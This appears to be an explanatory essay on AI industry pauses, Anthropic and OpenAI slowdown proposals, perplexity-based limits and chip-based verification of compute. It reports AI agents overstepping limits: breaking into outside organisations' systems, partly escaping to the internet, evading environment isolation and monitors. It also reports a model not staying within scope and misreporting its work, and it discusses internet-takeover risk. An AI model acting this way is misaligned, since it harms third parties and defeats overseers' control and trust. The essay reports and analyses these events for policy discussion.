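Anthropic had long promised to pause development of a model if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that promise in the version of its safety policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor.

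Over the summer, agents being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations' systems. In the most serious case, in July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Both companies then stopped some of their work. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had paused certain frontier training for two weeks while it improved the isolation and monitoring of its systems. It held back some larger training runs for longer, and restarted the largest on 28 August. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

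On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down. His reasons were that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm that behaved like the one in July might be able to take over the entire internet. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) linked his plan to an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, and named his goal after it.

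He wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had, without any halt to training. His plan has three steps:

1. Every leading company gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

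Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He calls today's models an "almost endless gold mine of insight", and so thinks an extra year or two would be well spent. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that he also wants limited exemptions from competition law, because rival companies that agree to slow down together could otherwise break it.

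Anthropic committed to the first step, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed it. Anthropic has also said that it would slow or temporarily pause its work if its global competitors verifiably did the same, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*. A player in a stag hunt would make the same offer, but it is worth little until someone can verify what competitors are doing. Elon Musk said in March that his company xAI might fully automate the improvement of its models by the end of 2026, and no later than 2027, according to the same article.

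### September and October 2026

OpenAI soon had to stop again. In September a research model got partly through to the internet by exploiting a mistake in how its environment was set up, and the company halted training of its strongest models. OpenAI used the pause to have teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Some succeeded, finding previously unknown flaws in the software, moving between systems and reaching the live internet. OpenAI said it found no route to the internet that agents could easily exploit while hiding their activity from its monitors.

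OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, with internet access blocked. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. METR and Redwood Research had found further weaknesses in a separate review. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not checked the fixes.

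In late September OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Bloomberg (2026) reports that the company said the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what kind of work it had done. Unlike a pause in training, this decision held back a finished product while OpenAI's research continued.

The US government showed little interest in a slowdown. President Donald Trump said on 26 September that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue* (2026). The US and China did take one step together. After a summit between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, the White House announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue about the most advanced systems. Neither limits research,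 though the channel could help each side judge how worried the other is.

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its main provisions are internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

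### November's release and new delay

On 17 November, less than two months after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, the model it rates High for AI self-improvement. Two days later Anthropic went public and raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

Then, on 30 November, Anthropic announced that it was putting off pretraining its next leading model from November to January at the earliest, though no incident had forced it to. Pretraining is the longest and most expensive stage of training. According to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, more than 100 technical employees who worked on making models more capable are moving to projects such as alignment. Smaller-scale research continues, so UA.News describes the pause as partial. Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic,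 still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build the technology first, its benefits are great, and he believes that people can build it safely.

Amodei also wants a law. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* gives the fullest summary of his proposals. Tests would be compulsory, and regulators could block a release, a training run or a company's internal use of a model. For 60 to 90 days after training a much more capable model, a company could not use it to develop the next ones, except for safety work. Anthropic will voluntarily try a shorter wait of 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier", according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*.

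A waiting period delays research by less than its full length, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new model would make research 20% faster, work that takes 14 days with the old model would take 11.7 days with the new one, so a 14-day wait delays research by 2.3 days. A 90-day wait delays it by 15 days. If the new model would double the speed of research, the delays would be 7 and 45 days. The rule therefore slows development most when each model is far better at research than the last, which is when the danger of runaway improvement is greatest, though even then a 14-day wait makes little difference.

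Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is scathing about the 14-day wait. He imagines that self-improvement takes six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level. Six waits would then add only 84 days, even if companies did no useful research during them. He compares the situation to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the only sensible thing is to stop the car.

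OpenAI responded on the same day with a proposal of its own. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods improve. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, its perplexity is

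(1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ))^(1/n).

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that gives every correct word a probability of 10% has a perplexity of 10. Developers can track perplexity throughout pretraining, so they could stop a run when it reached a limit, whereas most other tests work only on a finished model. But two companies' figures are comparable only if both companies use the same text and divide it up in the same way. A model can also become much more capable through later training or a better scaffold without getting better at predicting text.

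Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go much further and have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

### What the companies gave up

The companies have shown that they can stop. OpenAI suspended its most important work twice within about two months, and it says the September pause came at a "real competitive cost". Anthropic has delayed a model without an incident forcing it to. These cases are evidence against the claim that competition makes even a short stop impossible.

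These pauses are weaker evidence that companies would accept a long stop. Most followed an embarrassing security failure, and OpenAI's lasted only until it fixed the fault. Investors did not seem to mind Anthropic's delay. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a Reuters report that the company's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, although many things can move a share price.

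The pauses have also been small compared with how fast progress has become. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before. If all progress at the company stopped for six weeks and then resumed at the same rate, its models would still improve about 1.7 times as fast as they used to, averaged over the whole year. The real loss will be less than that because smaller-scale research continues.

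METR's assessment ran from August to October, so the acceleration it measured overlapped with Amodei's first call to slow down, as ETV Bharat points out. This doesn't show that the call was insincere, because work on the models had begun before it and a change of policy takes months to affect test scores. January's decision on whether to begin pretraining will be a better test, because Amodei has said he will extend the delay if security hasn't improved enough.

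Both companies ask for binding rules because they can't be sure what their rivals are doing. OpenAI says it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow similar standards. It argues, as quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*, that shared standards are needed to avoid penalising the most cautious developers. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports most of Amodei's proposals but doubts that risk reports and audits will have much effect. A company could follow the letter of the rules without serving their purpose, and Anthropic already keeps one safety framework for California's AI law and another for its own use. He also thinks the outside evaluators don't get all the access an employee would have, because the companies have trade secrets to protect.

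A regulator would also need information that companies don't publish. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the research organisation RAND, notes that no AI company systematically reports how much of its research is automated, how much compute goes to experiments that AI directs, or how much of a model's improvement comes from AI's own ideas. The paper's policy proposals are meant to work reasonably well whether self-improvement turns out to be fast or slow. It also treats research agents inside a company as a security problem today. These agents have access to the most sensitive code, data and models, so an attacker who took control of one could subtly influence later systems.

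### How chips could make a limit checkable

The ban on germ weapons failed partly because nobody could check whether countries were obeying it. Large-scale AI training is easier to check, because it depends on chips that only a few companies can make. TSMC manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips, using lithography machines it needs from ASML. Governments could therefore require a record of every chip that leaves the factory and of every later sale.

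The next step is to confirm where the chips are. A trusted server can send a chip a message that only that chip can answer correctly, and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,500 kilometres from the server. The original version of the Chip Security Act required exported AI chips to have some way of confirming their location. According to Zvi, the act is one of three bills that Amodei supports.

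Large sites are also hard to hide. With their servers and cooling, 100,000 H100 chips use roughly 150 megawatts, enough to power more than 100,000 American homes. Power lines and cooling equipment on that scale show up in satellite images.

A building full of chips could be training a new model or just answering customers' questions, so inspectors would need a way to tell which. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that each chip occasionally save a short fingerprint of the weights it was working on, and that the developer keep a full record of the training. An inspector could then rerun a brief stretch of that training and compare the result with the fingerprint. Inspectors could catch a large secret run by checking chips at random. If the run used 1% of all registered chips, checking 300 would give them a 95% chance of finding at least one chip from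 the run.

No government operates such a system, and most existing chips lack the features it would need. But new chips would outnumber them fairly soon. If the world's AI computing capacity keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, today's capacity will be only about 9% of the total in two years.

### What would weaken the checks

More efficient algorithms weaken any limit based on chips. If efficiency triples every year, about 1,200 chips could replace today's 100,000 after four years. They would use less than two megawatts and fit in an ordinary commercial building. The unregistered 9% would also become far more useful. Governments could lower the permitted number of chips every year, but they would soon have to inspect universities and small companies. Amodei prefers limits on what a model can do, which better algorithms don't undermine. But inspectors can test a model only if its developer hands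 it over, which a secret developer won't do, whereas they can count chips from outside.

Smuggling already happens on a large scale. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. That many would be enough for a very large training run if they were all in one place. A developer could also divide a run among several smaller sites, though slow connections between them make training less efficient. Or it could rent chips in another country, which is why Amodei wants to restrict China's remote access to data centres as well as its chip purchases. China is also building its own chip industry, and an American or Taiwanese register would not include the chips it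 makes.

Open weights let people skip the most expensive stage of training. The agents in RSI Arena had at most 1,000 hours of chip time to turn a base model into an assistant. A single chip provides that in six weeks, and no inspector would notice it. Copying is even harder to police because it needs no training. Controls on chips could therefore slow the training of new leading models for some years, but they would do almost nothing to stop people or agents from copying existing open models.
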